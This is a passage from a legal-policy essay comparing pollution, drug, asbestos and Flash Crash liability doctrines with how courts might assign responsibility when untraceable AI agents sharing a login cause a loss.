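C. H. Landers challenged this rule before the Texas Supreme Court in *Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co* (1952). He had drained and cleaned a small lake and stocked it with fish. According to his complaint, the Disposal Company's pipeline broke around 1 April 1949, and 10,000 to 15,000 barrels of salt water ran over his land into the lake. A Sun Oil pipeline broke at about the same time, and a stream carried oil and more salt water into the lake. Landers lost all his fish, worth at least $126.15, and sued both companies together for the whole loss.

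The trial judge told Landers to sue each company separately and dismissed his claim for damages when he refused. Separate suits would have been hopeless, because in each one Landers would have had to prove what part of the damage that company's salt water had done. The Texas Supreme Court thought the old rule rested on a belief that victims should recover nothing rather than let any wrongdoer pay for more than its own part of the damage. The court abandoned that rule, so each wrongdoer now owes the whole loss if several cause an "indivisible injury", meaning one that nobody can apportion among them with reasonable certainty. The victim can sue any or all of them, and a company that is sued alone can bring the others into the case.

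The court drew on an argument by the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. Courts had long held wrongdoers who acted together liable for the whole loss, and Wigmore suggested that they did so to spare the victim the impossible task of proving who caused which part. That proof is just as impossible when wrongdoers act independently, so he thought the same rule should apply.

The new rule covers only damage that nobody can divide among the polluters. The Disposal Company's salt water had also killed trees and grass on its way to the lake, and Sun Oil did not have to pay for those.

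In *Michie v. Great Lakes Steel Division* (1974), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, extended this reasoning to air pollution. Thirty-seven people from thirteen families near LaSalle, Ontario, sued three companies that ran seven plants across the Detroit River. Each plaintiff claimed between $11,000 and $35,000 for harm from the fumes, and none claimed that the companies had acted together. The companies argued that each could owe only its own share. That would have kept some claims out of federal court, which could hear a plaintiff's claim only if more than $10,000 was at stake. An $11,000 claim split three ways falls below that. The Sixth Circuit had to predict how Michigan's courts would decide, and it concluded that each company could owe the full amount.

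The Sixth Circuit relied on a 1961 Michigan decision about a series of car crashes. Under that decision, jurors who can reasonably divide the injuries among the wrongdoers must do so, even if it is difficult. If they conclude they cannot, the injury counts as indivisible and each wrongdoer is liable for all of it. The Sixth Circuit said this moved the burden of proof from the injured party to the wrongdoers. It illustrated the injustice of the old rule with a 1932 case in which a car hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of a streetcar, which hit him again. His widow lost because she could not show which impact had killed him.

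The Sixth Circuit also quoted a textbook that distinguishes injuries that are indivisible even in theory, such as a death, from those that are indivisible only in practice, such as the pollution of a stream by several factories. Nearly all courts already allowed full recovery for the first kind, and they disagreed mainly about the second. If all three hauliers' agents sent wrong counts, D's loss looks more like the first kind, because the control system cut the cooling once and all the fish spoiled together. D would then have a stronger case than Landers had.

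Both courts ruled before trial, assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and neither awarded damages. The change also came late. An Indiana court had held two polluters of a stream liable for the whole damage in 1895, and Wigmore published his argument in 1923. But in 1952 the Texas judges still found that courts almost everywhere except Oklahoma and Kansas refused to hold independent polluters of someone's air or water liable for the whole damage. Courts can therefore rule on collective harms without tracing them, but for a long time they ruled against victims who lacked the same evidence that D lacks.

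### Superfund and the railroads' 9%

In 1980 Congress passed the statute usually known as Superfund, which set up a $1.6 billion fund to clean up hazardous waste sites. The government can recover its costs from a site's owners and operators, and from companies that arranged for waste to go there or transported it. These parties are liable even if they were not careless. An earlier draft had made them jointly and severally liable, but Congress removed those words before passing the bill.

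A federal trial court in Ohio had to decide what the removal meant in *United States v. Chem-Dyne Corp* (S.D. Ohio, 1983). The government had sued 24 companies over a treatment plant that held about 608,000 pounds of waste from 289 generators and transporters. Some of the waste had mixed, and nobody had established where it came from. The parties also disagreed about which wastes had reached the groundwater. The amount a company sent was a poor guide to the harm it caused, since a small quantity of a very toxic chemical can do more harm than a large quantity of a mild one.

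Chief Judge Carl Rubin concluded that Congress had left the question to the common law, which judges develop case by case. Companies that had together caused a single harm would therefore each be liable for all of it, unless they could prove a reasonable basis for dividing it. The 24 companies had not proved one, and he refused to rule before trial that each was liable only for its own share.

A 1976 statute already required companies handling hazardous waste to keep records of it, but it could not produce records for waste that was already in the ground. Congress therefore used both approaches that people now debate for AI agents. It required records for future waste, and for old sites it created liability that did not depend on records.

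*Burlington Northern v. United States*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision that FindLaw reproduces, is the most detailed example of a court dividing pollution damage without good records. Brown & Bryant began distributing farm chemicals in Arvin, California, in 1960. It owned 3.8 acres there and leased another 0.9 acres from two railroads in 1975. It spilled chemicals for 28 years and was insolvent by 1989. By 1998 the federal and California governments had spent more than $8 million on the site.

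Nobody had recorded how much Brown & Bryant spilled on each piece of land each year. The trial judge estimated the railroads' share by multiplying three percentages and adding a margin for error:

| Step | Figure used | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The railroads' share of the land | 19% | 19% |
| Share of the operating period in which Brown & Bryant leased their land | 45% | 8.6% |
| Share of the contamination due to the two chemicals that mattered on their land | 66% | 5.6%, rounded up to 6% |
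| Margin for error | Half as much again | 9% |

The appeals court found this method too crude and held the railroads liable for everything. It pointed out that neither the size of the land nor the length of the lease reliably measures damage. The method does treat every acre and every year as equally polluted, and the judge knew that they were not.

The Supreme Court accepted the 9% anyway, mainly because other evidence supported it. The worst pollution was in an unlined sump and pond at the opposite end of the site from the railroads' land. Brown & Bryant had done most of its mixing, loading and unloading on its own land, and the trial judge had found that spills on the railroads' land caused at most 10% of the contamination. The Supreme Court conceded that the 66% figure had less support, but the error was harmless because land and time alone give about 9%, and the margin for error had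 cancelled the reduction for chemicals.

So a rough proxy can be enough if independent evidence supports a similar number. A proxy for each haulier's contribution to D's loss would need the same kind of support. Each agent's messages would be easy to count, but A's agent could have sent 90% of them and still have contributed little to the error.

Justice Ginsburg dissented. Both sides had argued for all or nothing, so the trial judge had worked out the division without their help, and she wanted to send the case back so they could respond to it. The government had told the Court that nothing in the record showed that damage was proportional to the volume of chemicals. It also objected that nobody had asked what the clean-up would have cost if only the railroads' land had been polluted. The second objection matters because a small addition to a polluted site may cost almost nothing extra to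 remove, or may make an expensive treatment necessary.

### Who pays for the companies that cannot

The decision was expensive for the governments. The trial judge had also ordered Shell, which had sold Brown & Bryant two of the pesticides, to pay 6%. But the Supreme Court held that Shell owed nothing, since it knew about the spills but had not intended them. Brown & Bryant had no money, so nobody was left in the case to pay the other 91%. Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009), a law firm's note, calls the decision a stark shift away from joint and several liability that left the government with no way to recover a substantial "orphan share".

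Joint and several liability would have put that share on the railroads, and this is the main criticism of it. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the Superfund bill, objected in 1980 that it could make people pay massive costs even if they had contributed "only minimally (if at all)". Joint and several liability also gives a plaintiff a reason to pursue the richest defendant rather than the most responsible one. Many US states have since limited the rule by statute. In Texas, a defendant now generally owes the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the responsibility. However, a Texas appeals court concluded in 2018 that the *Landers* rule survives.

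The usual reply is that somebody has to bear the insolvent company's share, and a party that contributed to the harm should bear it before one that did not. Ginsburg made a similar point about Shell when she wrote that Superfund was meant to put the cost on contributors rather than taxpayers. This is a strong argument for charging a careless company, but a weaker one for charging the railroads, which were liable because they owned the land they had leased out, less than an acre.

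Joint liability is also known for causing more litigation, because the liable parties then dispute how much each should contribute. In a Superfund case from South Carolina, waste generators went to the US Supreme Court over whether a trial court may postpone their contribution claims to a separate proceeding, according to a Department of Justice brief in the case.

But several liability does not avoid the dispute over shares. The railroads in *Burlington Northern* first sued in 1992. The trial judge held a six-week trial in 1999 and issued a judgment with 507 findings in 2003, and the Supreme Court settled the dispute over the 9% in 2009. The victim has to wait for that dispute to end under several liability, but can be paid first under joint liability while the wrongdoers argue among themselves. That seems fairer if all of them did something wrong.

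The two kinds of dispute also use different evidence. A court deciding whether a defendant owes only part of the loss may consider only evidence about the damage. When companies later seek contributions from each other, the court may also consider what is fair, including how careful each company was. The graph of heavy, moderate and light blame that Mukherjee and Chang propose would therefore fit contribution disputes better. A judge could use it to divide D's loss among the hauliers after D had been paid.

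### A share of the world's emissions

Climate lawsuits are the extreme case of mixed pollution, because everyone on earth contributes to the harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru, sued the German energy company RWE in 2015. He argued that its emissions had helped melt glaciers above a lake that could burst and flood his house. He wanted RWE to pay only a part of the cost of flood protection, equal to its share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions, which he put at 0.38% by the end of the case. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* puts his claim at roughly 17,000 euros, which implies a total cost of about 4.5 million euros.

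A regional court in Essen dismissed the claim in 2016. According to the law firm Ashurst, the court reasoned that the flood risk would still exist without RWE's emissions, and that all companies' emissions had mixed too thoroughly to link any of them to a particular harm. Every emitter could make the same argument, and so could the three hauliers if two reports of zero were enough to cut the cooling.

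The Higher Regional Court in Hamm disagreed, and in May 2025 it set out how RWE could be liable. If Lliuya's factual claims were right, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the harm, even though others had contributed. The court considered RWE's share substantial because it compared the company with other emitters rather than with the world total. One study ranks RWE 42nd among the companies that have emitted the most. The court also thought that RWE could have recognised the danger since the mid-1960s and that its government permits did not oblige Lliuya to tolerate a threat to his property. A commentary from LSE points out that he could sue one contributor without suing the others.

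Lliuya still lost, because he could not show that his own house was in enough danger. The court's experts estimated about a 1% chance that a flood would reach it within 30 years. Lliuya wanted the court to multiply this by two to four, because climate change is making the mountains less stable. The court thought that its experts had already taken climate change into account, and added that even the higher figure, below 5%, would be too low.

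It is uncertain how much this decision helps other victims. Morgan Lewis' *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the court's views on liability were not binding, since it dismissed the claim for another reason. Lexxion's *C2LI Litigation Brief #2/2025* (2025) explains that the court found the claim legally coherent assuming the facts Lliuya alleged were true. The court never had to decide whether science can connect RWE's emissions to this lake. RWE (2025) argues that holding German companies liable for global climate change would have unforeseeable consequences for German industry.

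Columbia's commentary distinguishes three steps in proving that connection. Scientists have to show that emissions warm the climate, that a known share of them came from one company, and that the warming caused a particular harm. RWE's percentage belongs only to the second step, and interaction logs have a similar limit. The third step is its own field of research. *Constructing the causal chain* (Walker-Crawford, Petkov and colleagues, June 2026) is a guide to this kind of science for cases that try to make polluters pay.

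Emission shares also depend on choices, though they look more exact than land area. Lliuya originally claimed 0.47% but lowered this to 0.38% because RWE's share seemed to have fallen, according to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*. The Bundestag research service's *Haftung für globale Emissionen* mentions that RWE's share is 0.38% of industrial CO2 emissions but only 0.24% of all CO2 emissions. At 0.24%, RWE would owe about 10,700 euros rather than 17,000.

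Making each company pay only its share avoids the complaint that one company pays for everyone. But even if Lliuya had won, he would have had to get the other 99.62% of the cost elsewhere, and suing thousands of emitters for a few euros each would not be worth it. Four residents of the Indonesian island of Pari have used the same method in Switzerland against the cement company Holcim, whose share they estimate at 0.42%.

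### How far the analogy reaches

In all these cases the plaintiffs knew whom to sue. Landers could see whose pipelines had broken. The families in Ontario lived across the river from the plants. Property records connected the railroads to the land in Arvin, and RWE did not dispute that it ran power stations. Factories and pipelines stay where they are, their owners need permits, and spilled chemicals leave traces in the soil. These things helped identify defendants, although nobody designed them for lawsuits. An AI agent may leave nothing comparable, especially if it shares a login and its operator deletes it afterwards.

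The analogy therefore fits the version of the accident in which all three agents sent wrong counts. D knows that A, B and C all contributed, and a court could require each of them to pay for the whole loss unless that party proved a smaller share. The court would not need a new identifier to do this. Logs would mainly help the hauliers, who would want to use them to reduce what they owe.

The analogy is much weaker in the version where the shared login sent a single false message. The Sixth Circuit shifted the burden of proof on the assumption that the plaintiffs would first prove several companies liable. D cannot do that, because two of the three hauliers had nothing to do with the message. The pedestrian's widow had a similar problem because she could not say which impact killed her husband, but both vehicles had certainly hit him. D has no such evidence against each haulier.

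Another difference is that pollution usually adds up. More salt water in a lake generally means more damage, so it makes sense to look for each polluter's share even when it is hard to measure. AI agents, however, react to each other. If B's agent copied A's wrong count and C's agent then treated the two matching counts as confirmation, the three errors could not be added together as separate amounts. A court could still hold all three companies liable for the whole loss, but there would be less of a separate share to estimate with a proxy such as land area or emissions.

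Few of these rules are legal fictions, though people often cite pollution law as an example of them. When the Texas court made both companies liable for all the fish, it decided who should lose if nobody could tell how many each had killed. It did not pretend that each had killed them all. The railroads' 9% was an estimate, and the Supreme Court openly discussed its weaknesses. The pollution cases are therefore a more comfortable precedent for judges, who can shift a burden of proof without claiming to know what they do not.

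Superfund comes closest to solving the problem of missing identity. Under the statute, a company that arranged for hazardous waste to go to a site can be liable if substances of that kind leak from the site, and the government does not have to prove whose drum leaked. A similar rule for D would make a haulier liable for letting its agent use the shared login, whichever agent sent the message. But Congress created the Superfund rule, which applies only to people with a defined connection to a hazardous site.

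## Drugs and asbestos: ruling when the responsible producer cannot be known

Courts have also ruled for victims who could not identify who had harmed them. In November 1945 Charles Summers went hunting quail in California with two other men. When a bird flew up between them and Summers, both men fired toward him from 75 yards away, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had loaded the same size of shot, and the trial court could not tell whose pellet it was. Each man was therefore about equally likely to have fired it, which is not enough to prove a case against either.

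In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California nevertheless held both men liable for the whole injury. It shifted the burden of proof, so either man could escape liability by proving that the pellet was not his. Without that shift, each could have blamed the other, and Summers would have received nothing. One of the men had to pay for an injury he had not caused, but he had carelessly fired towards a man whose position he knew. That makes the rule easier to accept than it would be for the three hauliers, two of whom may have done nothing wrong.

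### Two hundred makers of the same drug

Drug companies sold DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to American women between 1941 and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. An estimated 1.5 to 3 million women took it while pregnant. The drug could cause cancer in their daughters, which took at least ten or twelve years to appear. By then the daughters usually could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. Pharmacists had filled prescriptions with whatever brand they had in stock, and the manufacturers sold through wholesalers and kept no records of patients.

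About 200 companies had made DES. Judith Sindell, who had developed a tumour, sued eleven of them, and only five were still in the case when it reached the Supreme Court of California as *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The court thought the rule from the hunting accident could not apply unchanged, because both possible shooters had been in court, whereas perhaps none of these five companies had made the pills that Sindell's mother took.

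The California court also considered a theory from a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps. Six manufacturers made up almost the whole US blasting cap industry and had left some safety work to their trade association, so the judge was willing to treat them as jointly controlling the risk. He warned that this might be unreasonable in an industry with many small producers. The California court declined to extend the theory to 200 drug companies, which had no such arrangement and whose standards the government largely set.

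The court instead divided liability by market share. The plaintiff must sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each company pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills.

Suppose that company X sold 20% of the DES and that 100 women each suffered $1 million of harm. If every woman could identify the maker, X would be the sole defendant in about 20 cases and would pay about $20 million. If none could, X would pay 20% of the damages, or $200,000, in each of the 100 cases, also totaling $20 million. Dividing liability by market share therefore makes X pay about the right total, although in any single case there is an 80% chance that X did not make the pills.

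Justice Richardson dissented. He thought a court should not make a company pay one plaintiff just because it had probably injured others. He also wanted to leave the decision to the California legislature, which was considering a bill on DES. The majority replied that the bill would pay for education and screening, not for the injuries. Neither side proposed waiting for better evidence. Waiting would have made little sense, since the evidence was missing mainly because so much time had passed.

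The rule still let the parties use evidence that already existed. One company had left the case by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born. Maureen Rogers, whose appeal the court heard together with Sindell's, had since named Eli Lilly as the maker of her mother's pills, so the new rule would matter to her only if she could not prove that Lilly made them.

### How far other courts went

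The meaning of "substantial share" was still open. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a company's 10% share of nationwide DES sales was not enough. Richardson had also complained that the companies in court might have to cover the whole loss even if their combined share was less than the whole market. In 1988 the court ruled that each company owed only the part of the loss that matched its market share. A woman who sues companies that together held 90% of the market therefore recovers at most 90% of her loss.

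In other states, the highest courts of Missouri, Iowa and Illinois refused to adopt market share liability, even for DES. New York's highest court adopted it in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), after the state legislature had allowed one year for bringing DES claims that were out of time. The court based each company's share on national sales, and a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share even if it could prove that the mother had not taken its pills. Better evidence about the individual case would therefore free a company in California but not in New York, where the court wanted each company to pay for the overall risk it had created.

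Courts have mostly limited market-share liability to interchangeable products. In 1987, Ohio's Supreme Court refused to apply it to asbestos products because they contained different amounts and kinds of asbestos, so two companies with equal sales could have created very different risks. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it for lead paint in 1997 for similar reasons.

### Asbestos and the limits of medicine

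English judges faced the problem with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Asbestos causes almost all cases, typically 30 years or more after exposure. Breathing in more asbestos raises the risk of the disease but does not make it worse once it has started. In 2002 doctors could not say whether one fibre, a few or many had triggered the disease. A worker exposed to asbestos at several workplaces could not show that any one employer had probably caused the disease, and the Court of Appeal dismissed three such claims.

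In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed that decision. It finished hearing the case on 9 May and announced the result a week later, five weeks before it published its reasons. In *Asbestos ruling may have wide implications for other negligence and product liability*, the law firm CMS connects the timing with the terminal illness of one claimant, Mr Matthews. Nine years after the ruling, doctors still could not establish whose asbestos had caused a patient's mesothelioma. Patients with the disease live for about fourteen months on average after diagnosis, so few claimants would have lived to hear the result if the judges had waited for that evidence.

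Under the new exception, an employer that had wrongly exposed a worker to asbestos was liable if it had materially increased the worker's risk of the disease. Lord Bingham admitted that it can be unjust to make an employer pay without proof that it caused the harm, but he thought it much more unjust to leave the victim with nothing when every employer that might have caused the disease had broken its duty to protect him.

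The judges wanted to keep the exception narrow, although they described its limits differently. Lord Bingham listed six conditions, including that current science made proof impossible. The judges also distinguished an earlier case about a premature baby who went blind. Doctors had carelessly given him too much oxygen, but four other conditions could equally have blinded him. The House of Lords overturned the ruling in his favour and ordered a new trial on the cause. Lord Hoffmann later explained that the competing causes must work in the same way. D would meet this condition if the only question was which agent sent the false message, but not if a database fault could equally have emptied the stock record.

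### Two revisions in one year

The judges in 2002 had not decided how much each employer should pay. That mattered because many employers had gone out of business by the time their workers fell ill. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords heard three such cases. In one, Mr Patterson had breathed in asbestos at four companies, and two insolvent ones accounted for 83.22% of the time he was exposed. The solvent companies argued that they should pay only for their own part of the risk.

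Most of the judges agreed. Lord Hoffmann reinterpreted the 2002 exception to mean that the damage an employer had done was creating a risk of the disease rather than causing it. A court can divide that risk, unlike the disease itself. If the court divided the risk by time alone, Patterson's two solvent employers would together owe £16,780 of a £100,000 claim, and his family would lose the rest.

This avoided a legal fiction that one reading of the 2002 decision required. Lord Hutton had thought the law should infer that each exposure caused the disease, although nobody could show that it had. Lord Hoffmann did not have to pretend to know which employer had caused the disease, but under his approach victims received less compensation whenever an employer was insolvent.

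Parliament overruled him less than three months later. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes every responsible employer liable for all the damage the disease caused, jointly and severally with the others, and Parliament applied it to earlier cases too. The section covers only mesothelioma, and only when the nature of the disease and the state of medical science make it impossible to determine with certainty which exposure caused the illness.

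The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) shows how harsh the combination can be. Enid Costello worked at a factory from 1966 to 1984 and died of mesothelioma in 2006. Her employer had exposed her to only a little asbestos. The trial judge found that this had raised her risk by 18%, from the 24 cases per million attributable to asbestos in the general atmosphere to 28.39. On those figures, there was only about a 15% chance that the employer's asbestos had caused her disease. The judge dismissed the claim, but the higher courts held the employer liable in full.

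Several judges were unhappy with this result. Lady Hale found it hard to believe that the judges in 2002 had foreseen it, but she expected Parliament to intervene if the court abandoned the exception. Lord Brown saw no logical way to hold several careless employers liable without also holding liable a single employer that had added slightly to the background risk. He concluded that "the law tampers with the 'but for' test of causation at its peril" and warned future claimants to expect little flexibility outside mesothelioma cases.

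### What better evidence changed

Medical knowledge improved a little between 2002 and 2011. In 2006 Lord Hoffmann had treated each exposure as a separate chance of causing the disease, which fits the theory that a single fibre sets it off. By 2011 scientists had discredited the single-fibre theory. A cell seems to need six or seven genetic changes to become malignant, and asbestos may contribute to several of them.

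This made the exception easier to defend. If one fibre causes the disease, one employer is responsible and the others are innocent. If many fibres combine, several employers may have contributed, and the uncertainty is more about how much each contributed than about which one caused the disease. Lord Phillips thought this possibility justified limiting the exception to competing causes that work in the same way, even if it was not the judges' original reason for that limit.

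New evidence can also change the outcome in a few cases. Asbestos that a worker breathes in after the first malignant cell develops makes no difference, so an employer responsible only for that period is not liable. In 2002 doctors thought that this cell appeared about ten years before diagnosis, but by 2011 they thought it might be as few as five. An employer that first exposed a worker seven years before diagnosis could have escaped liability under the old estimate, but might not under the new one.

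Lord Phillips expected the exception to weaken or disappear if scientists discovered how the disease starts. Courts could then return to the ordinary burden of proof, because section 3 does not prevent them. But both sides in the 2011 case accepted that medical knowledge had not materially advanced, so the court did not have to test this. The two changes of 2006 came from a disagreement between the judges and Parliament about who should bear an insolvent employer's share, not from better evidence.

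The asbestos cases therefore support ruling before the evidence is complete and tying the rule to the gap in the evidence. They give less reason to trust courts to keep such a rule narrow while they wait. Within nine years, the exception grew from cases involving several careless employers to a case involving a single employer that was probably not responsible.

### Which AI agents these rules would fit

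Market share liability depends on a closed set of possible producers, products with similar risks, and a measurable market. The cold store case meets the first condition if only the three hauliers had the login. Cases where an agent causes harm over the open internet usually don't, because almost anyone could be operating the agent, including somebody running an open model on a private machine.

The risks are harder to compare for AI agents than for DES. DES had one formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it did, but agents differ in their models, prompts and tools. If company A's agent had to check a sensor before marking a hall as empty and company B's did not, splitting the damages equally would charge A too much.

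Market-share liability would better fit many copies of one model with the same settings. But if they all came from one vendor and the model was defective, D would know which producer to sue and would not need market-share liability. The closest match to DES would be an open model that many companies host and sell as practically the same agent, because a victim might then know which model caused the harm but not which company sold it.

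A court would also have to decide what to count when measuring each vendor's share. In Sindell's case, the court counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriage, because that use endangered daughters. The equivalent here would be messages that could change the stock record, and the shared login hides who sent them. A vendor's records might supply the numbers, but records that detailed would probably also show who sent the false message.

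If the court held each haulier liable for a third of the damages, each would owe D $300,000, and two innocent companies would pay $600,000 between them. In the DES cases, such errors roughly cancelled out because the same companies faced many similar claims, but the hauliers may never have another accident like this one.

The rule from the hunting accident has a different problem, because it applies only when every defendant was careless. A California appeals court applied this limit in 1978 in the case of a man injured by a defective sabre. Somebody had mixed it up with other sabres after the accident, and he could not tell which of two manufacturers had made it. Only one of them had made a defective sabre, so he lost against both. D would probably lose for the same reason if it could show only that one of three agents had misbehaved.

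D could try to show that all three hauliers were careless in letting their agents share a login. Lord Phillips thought it would be fair to hold four employers liable for a worker's disease if each had a 25% chance of having caused it and all the exposure was wrongful. The chance that each haulier was responsible is slightly higher. But wrongful exposure to asbestos makes the disease more likely, whereas sharing a login mainly makes a false message harder to trace.

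A 1970 drowning case, which Sindell's lawyers also relied on, is closer to D's. A father and son drowned in a hotel pool, and nobody saw how. The hotel had broken the law by not providing a lifeguard, who would have been a witness, so the Supreme Court of California put the burden of proof on the hotel. Separate logins would likewise have given D evidence of who sent the false message. But a lifeguard would probably also have saved the swimmers, whereas separate logins might not have prevented the message. D's argument would be stronger if a statute had required separate logins and the hauliers had ignored it.

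An English court would be less likely to help D. Lord Rodger thought the asbestos exception was for cases in which only scientific investigation could establish the cause. Here, an ordinary record made that night would have shown who sent the message. This counts against extending the exception to D, but it also makes a shifted burden of proof less harsh for hauliers than for asbestos employers, who could not discover how mesothelioma starts. A haulier can protect itself next time by giving its agent a separate login and keeping the log.

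## The 2010 Flash Crash and the audit trail built after it

The United States has already tried to introduce identifiers and logs across a whole market of automated traders. The effort became more urgent after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost more than 600 points in five minutes. At its lowest, the index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, but it recovered well over half of that before the close. According to Reuters (2020), nearly $1 trillion in market value temporarily disappeared.

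The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), starts with a fund manager that wanted protection against falling share prices. The press identified the firm as Waddell & Reed. At 2:32 pm it set a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this time it took about twenty minutes.

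The 9% target created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. In fourteen seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. All this trading raised the volume on which the program based its sales. If traders exchanged 100,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 9,000 in the next minute, even if most of that volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The price kept falling until an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. By then the selling had spread to individual shares, and some of them briefly traded for a cent.

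### Good records and a disputed cause

The regulators published a preliminary report after twelve days, but the full one took nearly five months. Share trading was hard to reconstruct because many exchanges and private venues each kept their own records. Futures trading was much easier to reconstruct because one exchange, run by CME Group, handled all E-mini trading. CME Group's executive chairman, Duffy (2010), told Congress that more than 250 firms and 9,000 user IDs had been active in the hour of the crash. The E-mini market therefore already had a separate login for each participant and a record of what each one did, which is roughly what D lacks in the cold store.

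People still disagreed about the cause. CME Group (2010) objected that the fund manager's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. It also considered the sale a legitimate hedge. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit", although he thought the big sale had put an already nervous market into shock. In *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, Varma complained that the report never explained the fourteen seconds. He asked why high-frequency traders ended up with 200 more contracts if they were desperate to get rid of them.

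*The Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kirilenko and co-authors, counts 15,422 traders in the contract that day, 16 of them high-frequency. In a paper on the same data, they concluded that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The record showed who had traded, but these disagreements were about what would have happened if one participant had behaved differently. That could not be settled from the record, and a complete log of the hauliers' messages might not settle it in their case either.

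Regulators acted to prevent another crash before there was agreement on what had caused this one. On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

### Fourteen years to build the audit trail

The SEC wanted better records as well. It got data from brokers mainly through a system called the electronic blue sheets, which covers only completed trades and so leaves out orders that a trader placed and then cancelled. Separate audit trails covered parts of the market, but the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining all these sources as slow, complex and prone to error.

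The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash, and adopted it as Rule 613 on 11 July 2012. The rule made the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, responsible for designing and running the database. The database was to track every order in US-listed shares and options from when a customer placed it until it was executed or cancelled. Entries would include the customer's identity and times to the millisecond, according to *SEC Adopts Rule Requiring Consolidated Audit Trail*, a note written at the time by the law firm Davis Polk.

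The SEC did not approve the exchanges' plan until November 2016. The exchanges' first contractor missed the starting date a year later, and they replaced it in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020, in five phases. On 15 July 2024, twelve years after the rule and fourteen after the crash, the exchanges told the SEC that the Consolidated Audit Trail was fully implemented.

The audit trail also cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Under the plan, the database was expected to receive roughly 14.6 trillion records a year, but in 2024 it received 154 trillion. Later savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

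Exchanges and brokers have fought in court over who should pay for the audit trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade association challenged the model, and on 25 July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down. National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) gives two of the reasons: the exchanges would have kept control of the database while brokers paid for it, and the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. According to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025), the ruling left the database running.

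In March 2026 the SEC adopted a two-year replacement funding model for the audit trail. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, it splits the audit trail's cost for each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The same challengers went back to the same court within days. In May, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, asked the court for permission to file a brief supporting them (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026).

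In response to privacy objections, the SEC first let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers and dates of birth, then the names and addresses of US individuals. In January 2026 it dropped all remaining customer details, including those of companies. The database still gives each customer a code, so an investigator can see that one customer placed orders through several brokers, but has to ask a broker whose code it is. This is probably good enough for enforcement, because brokers must still know who their customers are. Chocron and colleagues would trace an AI agent in a similar way, with the vendor disclosing the account holder's name only when an authorised investigator asks for it.

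The SEC (2026) also announced on 27 March, as one of several cost-saving measures, that everything older than three years may be deleted.

In April 2026 the SEC asked whether it needed the database at all (Mondaq, *The CAT's Ninth Life*). The exchanges answered that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). On 20 November the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the database itself, with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC considers the records necessary but thinks that having 29 co-owners has made the system hard to run. Exchanges and brokers must keep reporting while the proposal is pending. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* had reported in August that any change was unlikely before late 2027.

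The finished database would still not cover futures, only shares and listed options. In a second Flash Crash, it would show how the selling spread, but not a futures sale like the E-mini one that the official report blamed for starting the first. The SEC's new proposal would limit the data to authorised regulatory staff, so an investor who wanted to sue would have to get records from brokers and exchanges through disclosure orders, as D would from the hauliers.

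People who want logs first can fairly reply that regulators use the database, particularly to investigate traders who place and cancel misleading orders, which the blue sheets cannot show. Finance was an easy place to try this, though, because almost every order passes through a licensed broker and a single regulator can compel all the brokers and exchanges to report. Nobody has that power over everyone who runs an AI agent. But much of the cost and delay came from putting everyone's records into one database. Requiring each company to keep its own agents' logs and produce them when a court asks would avoid much of that expense.

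### The case against Navinder Sarao

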